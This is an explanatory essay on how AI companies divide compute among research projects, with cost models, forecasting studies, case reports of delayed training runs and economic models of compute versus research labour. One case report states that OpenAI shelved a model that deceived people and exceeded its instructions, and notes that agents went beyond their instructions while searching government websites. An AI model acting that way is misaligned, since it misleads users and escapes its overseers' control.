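Research leaders at AI companies have to divide up the machines without knowing which ideas will work, and outsiders don't know what share of those ideas succeed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described his company's process in a 2025 Core Memory podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. Every one or two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The research group had about 500 people at the time, fewer than two per project.

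### How companies divide their machines

The ranking affects how much computing a project gets, so researchers try hard to influence it. Chen told Core Memory that researchers were "very creative" in making backroom deals for chips, and that the hardest decision was telling a team that OpenAI could not fund its project. Exploration used more computing than training the models OpenAI released, which is consistent with Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took about a tenth of the company's R&D compute in 2024.

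By June 2026, OpenAI was trying to concentrate on fewer projects. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen described tying three to five large bets from each research division to the company's main plan. The divisions Chen named cover pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), reinforcement learning, and the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Managers get big blocks of computing for these bets, plus a flexible pool for anything else they believe in. Researchers can also change the plan by bringing strong evidence for an idea that nobody senior was backing.

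Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that any employee with an idea could use the company's training cluster without approval. The company assigned more people and chips once an idea showed promise. This system saves the time that others spend on proposals and reviews, but it presumably works only while the cluster has room for everyone's requests.

University researchers with only a few chips mostly have to choose projects that those chips can handle. One respondent to CSET's 2022 survey described doing this deliberately.

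### What leaders ask about a project

A project is easier to manage if the team can measure progress quickly. In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that AI suits scientific problems with a huge number of possible answers, a clear score to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Chen similarly told Latent Space that reinforcement learning has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply to creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about the same piece.

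A measure can also stop being useful. Chen said that models now get nearly full marks on many of the best-known tests, and that a team can raise a score by training on questions very similar to those in the test. OpenAI has separate teams for writing tests and improving models, so that the test writers have no reason to make the questions easy.

Leaders also have to decide who can do the work. Some researchers produce many ideas, a lot of them bad, before an excellent one. Others are better at quickly carrying out a clear plan. According to Chen, it usually takes six months to a year to see which newcomers will make a large contribution. Chen considers research taste "a little bit overrated" and thinks people develop it best by replicating papers they admire until the training curves match the published ones. This teaches them techniques that the papers don't mention.

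Even a good idea may need engineers who are busy elsewhere. Chen told Core Memory that much of the work on a large model is making small improvements in speed and numerical accuracy, and that a company that ranks scientists above engineers has "already lost the game".

Every project uses machines and people that could be doing something else, which made it harder for one of OpenAI's most successful projects to win support. When some of its researchers wanted to train models to reason at length before answering, the existing methods were working well, and colleagues asked why the company should spend resources on anything else. Chen told Latent Space that it took conviction from a few senior people, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, and a lot of persuasion to get the company behind the project, which led to o1. It would probably have ranked low if projects had been judged only on recent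 results.

### How a scaling ladder works

Before a company commits its largest machines, its leaders want to know whether small tests can predict the result. Suppose a team is considering a new method for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. It trains models with both the current method and the new one at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, finding good settings for each method at each size. Excluding the search for settings, these six runs use about 0.2% as much computing as the large run.

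The team then fits a curve to each set of three results, usually of the form

L = a × C^−b + c

where L is the loss, C is the computing used, and c is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how quickly the loss falls as runs grow. By extending both curves to 10²⁴ FLOP, the team gets a forecast of how much the new method will help.

The team can check the forecast with one more run at 10²² FLOP. If the result is close to the curve, the team tries the method in a near-frontier experiment. If the result is much worse, the team looks for a coding error or a badly chosen setting before concluding that the benefit shrinks with scale.

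The forecast can depend on very small differences in loss. Suppose the current method has a reducible loss of 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and an exponent b of 0.093, the value that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer. The new method starts with a loss 1% lower. With the same exponent, its compute multiplier is 1.11 at every size, but with an exponent of 0.095, the multiplier grows to 1.43 at 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP, the two exponents give losses that differ by only 0.006. Repeated runs of one method in the Google study had a standard deviation of 0.005, so the team would need several repeats to tell which exponent is right.

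The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and it came very close to the actual loss. The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using runs with up to a thousandth of the computing.

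But OpenAI was predicting how well one chosen method would work with more computing. Comparing two methods is harder, because the difference between them is usually much smaller than the improvement either gets from a larger run. The 2026 retest by Zhao and colleagues tested changes at two scales, and the smaller-scale results were a poor guide to which changes would help most at the larger scale.

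### The cost of each stage

In an invented example, a company spends its research money on three rounds of tests. It tries 100 ideas on small models, the best 20 in a medium-sized test and the best five of those in a large one, and one of the five works.

| Stage | Ideas tested | Cost per test | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Medium | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Large | 5 | 100 | 500 |
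| All stages | | | 800 |

The company saves 50 units if engineers halve the number used by the small tests. It saves 300 if it can identify the two most promising ideas from the medium tests and sends only those to the last stage.

The company gets this saving only if the idea that works is one of the two it picks. If it picks two of the five at random, it keeps the good idea 40% of the time and uses 500 units for an average of 0.4 successes. That is 1,250 units per success, compared with 800 for testing all five. To use fewer than 800 units per success, it must keep the good idea more than 62.5% of the time.

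In this example, producing more ideas doesn't reduce the number of units needed for each success. With 200 ideas of the same quality, the company would find two good ones and use 1,600 units, still 800 each. If it couldn't run more tests, the extra ideas would remain untested. The ability to predict large-scale results can therefore be worth more than the ability to produce ideas, because it lets the company skip the tests that use the most units. Better ideas would help too. If two ideas in every hundred worked and both reached the last stage, each success would take 400 units.

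### When to stop

The company can use the same figures to decide when to drop an idea. It gets one success for every 800 units it spends on new ideas, or 0.125 successes for every 100 units. A large test costs 100 units, so it is worth running only if the idea has at least a 12.5% chance of working. Each of the five finalists starts with a 20% chance. If an early sign of trouble lowers one idea's chance to 10%, the company should drop it and spend the money on new ideas, however much it has already spent.

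In practice, nobody knows these chances, and a disappointing result may come from a mistake in the code. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he keeps debugging when he believes something like the idea has to work. He bases that belief on the idea's simplicity and elegance and on a correct analogy with the brain.

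Such conviction helped the reasoning project at OpenAI, but it could also keep a bad project going for years. Before it starts a run, a team can limit this danger by writing down its forecast for the next rung of the ladder and the result that would make it stop. Regular reviews also force a decision. Chen told Latent Space that allocating computing is a chance to check whether people and machines are working on the highest priorities, and that even failed bets produce useful write-ups.

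### Testing experts and models on which idea will win

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured how well research results can be predicted. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which had done better on a set of at least three tests. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so their results were comparable. At least one of the two had appeared after the main AI model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the outcome.

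Twenty-five specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Choosing the best specialist on each topic after seeing the results raised this to 60%.

The specialists didn't agree with one another much either. On average, a specialist's answer matched the group's majority 75% of the time. But five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's toss counts towards the majority.

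Most AI models did no better. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, even when it could search for related papers. Wen, Si and colleagues then trained it further on 6,000 older pairs, and its score rose to 77%. On the 45 pairs that the specialists had judged, the trained system scored 64.4%. It got only seven more correct answers than the specialists' majority vote, so much of the difference could be luck. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas from an earlier study, whose results it had no access to.

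In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) regard filtering ideas as the new bottleneck, because AI systems can now produce them by the hundred. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public tables of test results. After training on these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy at picking the better idea, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5 without such training. A version trained to explain its choice scored 71.35%.

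Many of these pairs compare results from different papers, which may have used different amounts of computing or data. Wen, Si and colleagues avoided such pairs for that reason. Both teams took the right answers from published results. As the previous section showed, published gains often disappear when somebody tests both methods fairly. A model that learns to predict what papers report may therefore be worse at predicting what will work for a company.

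Some kinds of research have no test result to predict. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Claude had written the proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time. After it, agreement was 68% when the researcher also reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these judgements 77% of the time, drawing a score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first.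 On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the lowest score was 41%. Almost all the scores were within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Models often changed their estimates when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

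The 77% human agreement rate covers only pairs where one researcher saw a clear difference, so it overstates how well people agree about proposals in general. It also measures only agreement with an opinion, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have led to better research.

Suppose a judge scores the invented company's five finalists, with random errors that are equally large for every idea. A judge who prefers the good idea to any given bad one 60% of the time will rank it in the top two about 52% of the time. If the company tests only those two, it will need about 960 units per success, more than if it tested all five. At 77%, the good idea makes the top two about 74% of the time, and the company needs about 680 units per success. At roughly 68%, testing the top two takes as many units per success as testing all five.

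Trained models have passed that mark on published ideas. Finalists that have survived two rounds of tests would probably be harder to tell apart, although the judge would also have the results of those tests. If AI systems' judgement improves more slowly than their coding, the queue for large tests will get longer. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described a similar problem in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He said that models can write far more code than a person but don't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because work is held up where they have worse judgement or can't check themselves.

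### Whether ideas are scarce again

Sutskever told Patel that AI had returned to an "age of research". In his account, researchers tried many things between 2012 and 2020. From about 2020 to 2025, companies mostly scaled up one recipe, training on more text with more computing. By late 2025, he thought, their computers were so large that another hundredfold increase would help but would not transform everything. He said there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

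Sutskever named both ideas and the computing and engineering needed to carry them out as bottlenecks. In the 1990s, researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. Later breakthroughs needed surprisingly little computing. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI research in 2012, ran on two GPUs. No experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which Sutskever estimated were equal to about two modern ones.

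Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only after others had confirmed its value at larger and larger sizes. He asked how SSI would recognise the next Transformer among 50 ideas without the leading companies' computing power. Sutskever agreed about the history. He thought SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others that an idea was right, although building the best possible system would take much more.

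SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that large companies have to serve customers, develop product features and support many separate lines of research, so the gap in what they can spend on any one new idea is much smaller. This is plausible, but Sutskever also had an interest in investors believing it, because his company had less computing and no product.

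Some readers took the interview to mean that progress from larger models was about to stop. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing. Progress has not slowed since then, and METR found in October 2026 that research at Anthropic had accelerated.

A company with 300 projects has plenty to try, but Sutskever complains that AI companies are all trying similar things and lack ideas for a different way of learning. Adding AI models as researchers may not solve this. When Patel asked what a million copies of Sutskever could achieve, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. Sutskever thinks current models resemble one another because companies train them on much the same text. The models could therefore suggest many more projects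 without adding much variety.

### What quick and cheap projects crowd out

A team running three-day tests one after another can learn from about 120 results a year, compared with about 15 if each test takes 23 days. If leaders review priorities every month or two, the slower project will sometimes have only one new result, or none, since the last review. It also uses machines that could have run many smaller tests, so its expected benefit must be much larger for leaders to rank it as highly.

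Sutskever thinks a similar preference explains why companies liked scaling so much. They could be confident that adding data and computing to a known recipe would produce a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. Telling researchers to discover something offers no such assurance. Scaling therefore "sucked out all the air in the room", and everyone started doing the same thing. Chen told Core Memory that companies face a related temptation, because they can always release a small update that puts them ahead of a competitor for a few weeks or months.

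Research leaders are likely to pass over methods that help only in large models. They are also likely to pass over departures from the standard recipe, because a new approach usually starts out worse than one that thousands of people have refined. They may also neglect research without a clear score. Baig and colleagues point out that safety research often involves predicting what future AI systems might do, and that nobody can yet check such predictions against reality. Leaders who rank projects by measured gains would tend to put this work below a change that makes training 5% cheaper, even if the safety work mattered more.

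Still, research leaders have good reason to prefer quick, small tests. In the invented example, only one idea in a hundred works. If the company sent every idea straight to the last stage, it would spend 10,000 units per success instead of 800. An idea that can't be tested on a small scale, and has the same 1% chance of working, is therefore a good investment only if its success would be worth more than 12.5 times as much as an ordinary one. Few improvements to a training method are that much more valuable than the others, although reasoning models may have been.

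Research leaders can favour cheap experiments and still pursue ambitious ideas. AlexNet and the Transformer, for example, were cheap to test by today's standards. Teams that run cheap experiments also find out quickly when they are wrong and can move to something better.

OpenAI sets aside blocks of computing for large bets so that a few expensive projects don't have to compete with every small experiment. Its managers can also use flexible pools of computing for ideas that would rank poorly against other projects. Chen expects the time for large bets to be short. In June 2026, Chen told Latent Space that models were approaching the point where they could do research by themselves, and that the important question was whether any big bets remained to be made before then.

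## Case reports of large training projects that were delayed or fell short

A company can rank its priorities and use a scaling ladder and still end up with a large model that is late or disappointing. Four such projects are publicly documented in enough detail to examine. Some of the information comes from the companies, and much of the rest comes from newspaper reports that cite unnamed sources. A project is evidence of a bottleneck in one input if more of that input would probably have rescued it and more of the others would not.

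### OpenAI's GPT-4.5

OpenAI wanted GPT-4.5 to be a clear step beyond GPT-4. The company treats each whole number in the series as roughly a hundredfold increase in scale, so the half step to GPT-4.5 meant a tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that the project was probably also an attempt at GPT-5.

Most of what is known about GPT-4.5's training comes from OpenAI, in a recorded discussion between Altman and three members of the team. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of online notes, both quote it at length. The project began about two years before the discussion, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster was coming. The team prepared for a year before training started and made several very large trial runs. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers spread the job over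 more than one.

One speaker said a model had taken "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Deciphr AI's version of the quotation refers to GPT-4.5, but Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* says it was about GPT-4. Paino thought five to ten people could now repeat GPT-4. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a similarly capable model, using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 project. Doing something for the first time seems to take far more skilled labour than repeating it.

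OpenAI's team started the final run with many problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. New hardware failed often in the early weeks, and at one point the status page showed an estimate of two years for training. The most stubborn fault was a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps, which was rare enough to ignore. The engineers voted on its most likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in the simple summation function of PyTorch, a free software library that many AI researchers use. OpenAI's code used a part of the library that most people never use. Correcting the bug also fixed several other faults that had looked unrelated.

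*Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis by Dylan Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports another problem. It says OpenAI measured progress on its own private code, which the model should never have seen, but found partway through the run that some of this code had been copied from public sources and the model was reciting it from memory. Patel and his colleagues don't say how they know this. In the recorded discussion, the OpenAI team called the internal code its best test and said it was not publicly available. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had removed the copied parts by then.

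OpenAI kept repairing the system as it ran, which made it much faster, and released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Chen told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". But developers had to pay 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI was unsure whether to keep selling it to them. OpenAI wrote in the technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours.

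By then OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI estimates that a model given the new training for reasoning could match one with about ten times as much pretraining. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new techniques gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million without them. OpenAI therefore built GPT-5 on a smaller model, probably with less training compute in total.

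More chips would not have helped the team find the PyTorch bug, so the early trouble points to a shortage of engineering time and of experience at that scale. Team members said that they later ran short of data for some aspects of GPT-4.5, and that compute no longer limited the best models they could produce. The remark about compute concerned the size of model they could train, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI had chips to spare. Epoch AI argues that applying the reasoning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time or experimental compute than the company had.

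### Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, when it released two smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. In a press release quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns*, Meta called Behemoth "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" and a teacher for the new models. Meta also said Behemoth beat rival models on certain tests.

*The $70 Billion Question* (2025) gives the size of Meta's Behemoth model as 2 trillion parameters. The model used 288 billion of them at a time, according to Crouse (2025) in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. The project did not lack money, as Meta planned about $72 billion in capital spending in 2025, most of it on AI.

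In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had delayed its Behemoth model from April to June and then to the autumn or later. According to RTÉ's summary of the report, *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, engineers were struggling to improve the model, and staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to release. Meta didn't comment and had never publicly committed to a release date (Fortune, 2025).

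Patel and colleagues offer the most detailed diagnosis, although they present it as their own belief and name no source inside Meta. The first problem they describe is Behemoth's form of sparse attention, which divided a text into fixed blocks. In most layers, a word could draw only on earlier words in its own block, so the first word of each block had no context. This saves memory on long texts, but a model that reasons at length writes past the end of a block and loses track of what came before. Patel and colleagues think Meta missed the problem because it had no proper tests for long texts.

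Their second suspected cause is the way Behemoth used mixture of experts. In most such models, each word goes to the few parts of the network, called experts, that suit it best. Meta instead let each expert choose its words, which spreads the work evenly and keeps the chips busy. This suits training, where an expert can choose from perhaps 128,000 words at once, but a model answering a question produces one word at a time, so the experts have little to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and the result was worse than if it had used that method from the start. It also changed its source of training data during the run and struggled to clean the new data.

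Patel and colleagues add that nobody settled disputes between competing lines of research, and that some design changes went into the model without being properly tested on their own. If they are right, Behemoth shows what happens when a company skips tests at smaller scales before a large run. A long-text test on a medium-sized model would have taken very little compute compared with the final run.

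Meta responded by bringing in new leaders and staff. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, which put the company's AI research and product teams under new leadership. Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI at a valuation of about $30 billion, making the stake worth nearly $15 billion. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer to a recruit at $200 million over four years, a figure as hard to check as Altman's. They also report that Zuckerberg saw both talent and compute as weaknesses at Meta. The company began putting up data centres in tents to get chips running sooner.

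Judgement and coordination seem to have been the scarce inputs, since a larger cluster would only have trained the same flawed design faster. Experienced staff may also have been scarce. investingLive (2025), summarising the Journal's report, says that 11 of the 14 researchers behind the original Llama had left, but it is unclear whether their departure caused the trouble. Replacing a team also takes time. In July 2026, a year after the reorganisation, SemiAnalysis wrote that Meta appeared to have only just recovered from the setbacks of rebuilding.

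### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

After its reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, DeepSeek set out to train a successor. Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to three unnamed Financial Times sources cited in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

The Ascend chips kept causing technical problems. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted by OODA Loop, called this the main reason the model missed its planned launch in May. Outside experts find the explanation plausible. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at Berkeley, called Huawei's software inferior to Nvidia's, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Epoch AI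 found that Nvidia's links between chips were over ten times as fast as a standard connection used with the Ascend 910C, although Huawei has since developed a faster one.

ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that probably describes the same episode. Unnamed insiders said in the report that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, while it was adapting to new chips. They also said staff disagreed about the direction of training and found it hard to carry out some of Liang's demands. DeepSeek postponed work on images and video because it lacked computing power and cash, and it lost researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and others.

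The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and released DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026. It hasn't said exactly which chips it used. Huawei says its own chips were used for part of the training of Flash, the smaller of two versions, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how DeepSeek's engineers also redesigned the model to need less computing. A language model stores some values for every word it has processed and uses them to write each new one. V4 merges the stored values of neighbouring words. Some of its layers then use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge much larger groups and use all of them. With a text of a million word pieces, the larger version, Pro, needs 27% of the arithmetic per word piece and 10% of the storage of the previous model. V4 also keeps the values of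 the most recent words unmerged, so that the model can always use the words just before the one it is processing. According to Patel and colleagues, Behemoth's blocks had no such overlap.

A second change deals with slow links between chips. V4 is a mixture of experts, and its experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data all the time. The engineers split the work into small waves, so that a chip can calculate one wave while it sends and receives others. This hides the delay completely as long as

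chip speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

where h is the number of values that represent each word and d is the inner width of an expert. Sending one word to one expert takes 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes. In Pro, 2d is 6,144 operations per byte, so a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second needs a link of about 163 gigabytes a second. A faster link would add nothing. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and it made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives in ordinary use.

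These figures are for running a finished model, so training V4 may not have taken proportionately less computing. But reinforcement learning also requires a model to write many long answers, and DeepSeek reports speeds up to 1.96 times as high for that step. The company also trained most of V4 with Muon, the optimizer whose advantage Wen and colleagues expected to vanish in large models.

DeepSeek says V4's reasoning is three to six months behind that of the best models, and ChinaTalk thinks the gap is wider. DeepSeek said it could offer only limited service on Pro because of a shortage of high-end computing. ChinaTalk estimates that the 750,000 new Ascend chips Huawei planned to ship in 2026 equal about one week of American production, adjusted for quality.

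Of the four cases, this one points most clearly to computing as the bottleneck. In 2025, though, DeepSeek lacked chips that its staff knew how to use, and more Ascend chips would have helped little until engineers had made them reliable. Politics also makes the cause of the delay harder to judge. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television presented the delay as a strategic shift towards domestic chips. That explanation is more flattering than a failed run, and both may be partly true.

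### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra differs from the other three because OpenAI rejected it for how it behaved. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company planned to launch it in October 2026, only a month after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI has not disclosed what the model cost to train.

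Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI's confirmation makes the main facts more certain than those about Behemoth or DeepSeek.

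OpenAI cancelled the release. A few days earlier, it had paused training of its latest models after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It was the second such pause in three months, and the company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It is unclear whether the pause affected GPT-6.1 Astra.

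OpenAI lacked a dependable way to make a more capable model behave as intended. More computing could allow more attempts, and more researchers, human or AI, might find a better method, but training the same model for longer would probably not have solved the problem. A company can also discover such a failure only after it has paid for the training.

### Hidden failures and mixed causes

Outsiders know about Behemoth's delay largely because Meta had advertised the model before it was ready. If a company abandons a project before announcing it, there is usually no public record. Failures caused by a bad idea are probably underreported, because a company can quietly drop the idea after a medium-sized test.

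People can also easily blame a failure on problems that successful projects have too. The GPT-4.5 team said that a large run is very unlikely to start without bugs, and that about half of the alarming signs during training turned out to be harmless. If Behemoth had succeeded, few people would have asked why Meta changed its data partway through. To find out which faults matter, researchers would need equally detailed accounts of successful runs, which companies rarely publish.

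Most of these projects were short of several things at once, and one shortage can be mistaken for another. Meta could have tested every design change separately if it had had more chips, though it might have needed fewer tests with better judgement. DeepSeek could have avoided the Ascend problems with enough Nvidia chips or perhaps with another year. Asking which input would have rescued a project is still useful, but more than one may have been enough.

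A disappointing training run can still produce work that its developer or others can use. OpenAI used work from the GPT-4.5 project in GPT-4o, which came out nine months before GPT-4.5. Meta got two usable models, Scout and Maverick, by training them to imitate Behemoth's predictions, though Patel and colleagues think they inherited some of Behemoth's limits. DeepSeek published its designs, and Trivium China (2026) expects other Chinese developers to use them as a guide to working with too few chips and switching away from Nvidia.

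## Economic models of computing and research labour

A company that loses months to a failed training run may know that more engineers would have helped, but not by how much. Economists approach such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any mix of inputs. The debate about AI research has centred on the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, and mostly on its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing and research labour can replace each other.

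### The constant-elasticity formula

The formula is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

K is research compute and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. Y is research output, meaning the pace at which methods improve. All three are measured as multiples of their present levels, so today each equals 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much each input matters at the start. If a is 0.5, a 1% increase in either input raises output by 0.5%. The exponent r sets how easily one input can replace the other.

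Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by this percentage. The inputs are complements if r is negative, which puts the elasticity below 1, and substitutes if r is positive. The production function is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches 0 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

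When r is negative, extra labour can speed up research only up to a limit. As labour grows, L^r shrinks towards zero, so with K fixed at 1, output approaches a^(1/r) but never exceeds it. The table shows how much extra labour speeds up research when compute stays fixed and a is 0.5.

| Labour | r = 0 (elasticity 1) | r = −0.2 (0.83) | r = −0.4 (0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
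| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

A company that doubled its research labour would have to measure its progress to within about 2% to tell these models apart. Even a tenfold increase might not be enough, because r = 0 with a weight of 0.61 on compute gives the same 2.4-fold speed-up as r = −0.4 with equal weights. Modest speed-ups are therefore poor evidence about what a thousandfold increase in labour would do.

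The ceiling also depends heavily on a, which has received less attention than r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, each input's share of spending equals its weight. MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on all its staff, which suggests a compute weight of about 0.75. That weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to 4.2 for r = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.1 for r = −0.4. But spending shares are a good guide to the weights only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want and know what each is worth to them.

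### The case for a strong bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a shortage of compute would probably stop AI research from accelerating by itself. Its authors had earlier concluded that a runaway acceleration on a fixed stock of chips was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. They now think research also needs experimental data, which thinking can only partly replace.

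Part of their evidence is that, among the kinds of software they examined, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest improvement in methods, each about three- to fourfold a year. They add that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the coding in research without dramatic acceleration. For a numerical estimate, they use Oberfield and Raval's 2014 finding that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7.

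An elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between computing and research labour means r = −0.43. If the two inputs have equal weights, research could go at most about five times faster than today without more chips, however many AI researchers were added. The more familiar figure of about sixfold comes from rounding r to −0.4.

The manufacturing figure is a weak basis for this forecast, since a factory that makes washing machines can't learn much by making tiny ones. The argument from past automation is also out of date, because METR has since found that research at Anthropic accelerated in 2026. Epoch AI acknowledged that its evidence was low quality and could not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. It treated a runaway acceleration as unlikely by default.

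### Davidson's replies, starting with the weightiest

Tom Davidson of Forethought gave seven reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck, roughly ranked by importance. His top reason is that research has several routes to better AI, and progress can continue if just one of them avoids the bottleneck. Researchers might extrapolate from small tests, design experiments better, improve the software around a finished model, or use models to generate training data. The formula instead treats compute as an input to every route.

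This reply is strong if one route can produce large gains by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how it could fail. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 1,000. The run still needs just over half as much computing as before. Some routes also have low limits. If a program already runs a chip at 50% of its full speed, a rewrite can at most double that. AI research would then speed up for a while and slow down once it had used up the easy route.

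Davidson also thinks the ceilings are too low. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, which rules out r below −0.3, and he doubts a ceiling below 30. But the five researchers in Forethought's own interviews estimated an average speed-up of only about 5 from 900 times the labour. With equal weights, r = −0.4 gives 4.8, so their answers are consistent with a low ceiling. However, r = 0 with a weight of 0.76 on compute also gives 5, and under that model a million times the labour would give 26. The interviews therefore don't show whether the speed-up has a hard ceiling or keeps rising slowly as labour increases.

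Another reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. If methods become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given skill. Both inputs double, so research output doubles whatever the value of r. This is probably the most damaging reply to the formula as Epoch AI used it, but it is weaker if researchers must test their ideas near the frontier. In that case, a company that uses its better methods to train a more capable model needs equally large runs to test the next idea. Davidson answers that progress did not slow as near-frontier experiments became rarer, but Josephson points out that the smaller tests were growing at the same time.

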